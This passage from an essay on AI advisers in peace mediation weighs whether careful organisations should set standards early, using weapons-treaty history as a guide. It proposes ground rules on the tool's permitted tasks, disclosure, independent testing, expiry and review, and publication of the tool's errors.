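A defence ministry's tool for planning a buffer zone might count as military AI under the first three texts, while a civilian mediator's tool probably wouldn't. The EU's AI Act probably doesn't cover the mediator either. The first teams to use AI advisers in official talks will therefore have few outside rules to follow, and others may treat their practice as the standard.

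### The case for going first, openly

Some people will see this as a reason for careful organisations to go first. If they wait, the first well-known case may come from a delegation that has no duty to be fair and no interest in publishing its failures. A mediator who discloses her tool, has it tested and publishes the mistakes would set a standard for later users, and the parties could ask the next mediator to explain herself if she kept her own AI adviser secret.

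Practice could also lead to better rules. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for years about general terms such as "control", partly because they have few documented cases. A mediation team that has used a tool for six months can write a more specific rule, such as "the software must list every town for which it has no road data".

This argument depends on later users copying the safeguards along with the tool, but the safeguards take time and money. A second organisation might buy the same software, mention the first team's success and leave out the independent test. The first team might also succeed by luck. If its line happened to miss every important road, its weak checks would look adequate.

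The history of the weapons treaty gives some support for setting rules early. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before armies relied on them. Anti-personnel mines were already in wide use when the members failed to agree on a full ban in 1996. Canada and other willing states then made a separate treaty in 1997, and Norway led a similar effort that produced a cluster munitions treaty in 2008. Burkhalter notes that several countries have recently withdrawn from the mine treaty, so even a well-established rule can weaken.

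Mediators could follow the Canadian example on a small scale. A few organisations could adopt common rules for AI advisers without waiting for 128 states. Parties could then ask any mediator whether she follows the rules.

### What the parties could agree

The people in a negotiation can also set rules for themselves. The organisation that appoints a mediator can write limits on AI into her mandate, but those limits bind only her and her team. Ground rules that the parties sign at the start can bind the delegations too.

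Colombia's government and the FARC guerrillas signed rules for their peace talks in August 2012. The agreement limited each delegation to 30 people, with no more than ten in a session, and let them consult experts on agenda topics. A similar agreement today could specify whether an AI adviser counts as an expert and who has to approve its use.

The parties first need to settle which tasks the mediator's AI tool may do. A clause saying "AI may assist the mediator" would allow almost anything. A narrower clause could permit translation, summaries and searches of earlier agreements, but require both parties' written consent before a model proposes a line on a map. That wording would have covered the closed crossing.

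The ground rules could also put in writing the mediator's duty to disclose her use of AI to both delegations. The delegations, which have less to disclose, would promise only to say who verified their maps. A wider promise would be hard to enforce, because a delegate can use a chatbot on her own phone.

To make testing independent, the two technicians whom the parties send to inspect the tool could together choose a third specialist. The three would test the exact version the mediator planned to use and give both delegations the same report. If the supplier changed the model during the talks, they would repeat the main tests. The supplier shouldn't choose the testers, though it may have to pay them if the parties can't.

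A review after a fixed period, say 90 days, works only if permission to use the tool expires unless both sides agree to renew it. Otherwise the side that benefits from the tool can block any change, much as one state can in Geneva. Expiry lets either side end the use of a tool it no longer trusts, but it also gives a party that wants to stall an easy way to disrupt the mediator's work, so the team has to be able to carry on without the tool.

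The parties may also want to say that their consent applies only to these talks. Diplomats often add similar clauses stating that a concession doesn't prejudice a state's position elsewhere. Such a clause would make it harder to cite the parties' consent as acceptance of a legal rule, but it wouldn't stop other mediators from following their example.

A duty to publish could help those mediators. The ground rules could require a short public account of what the tool did, what it got wrong and who caught the errors, with names and bargaining positions removed. They should set the publication date in advance, for example two years after the talks end, and require publication even if the settlement has collapsed. If the parties could decide later whether to publish, they would be most tempted to cancel the account when it would reveal a failure.
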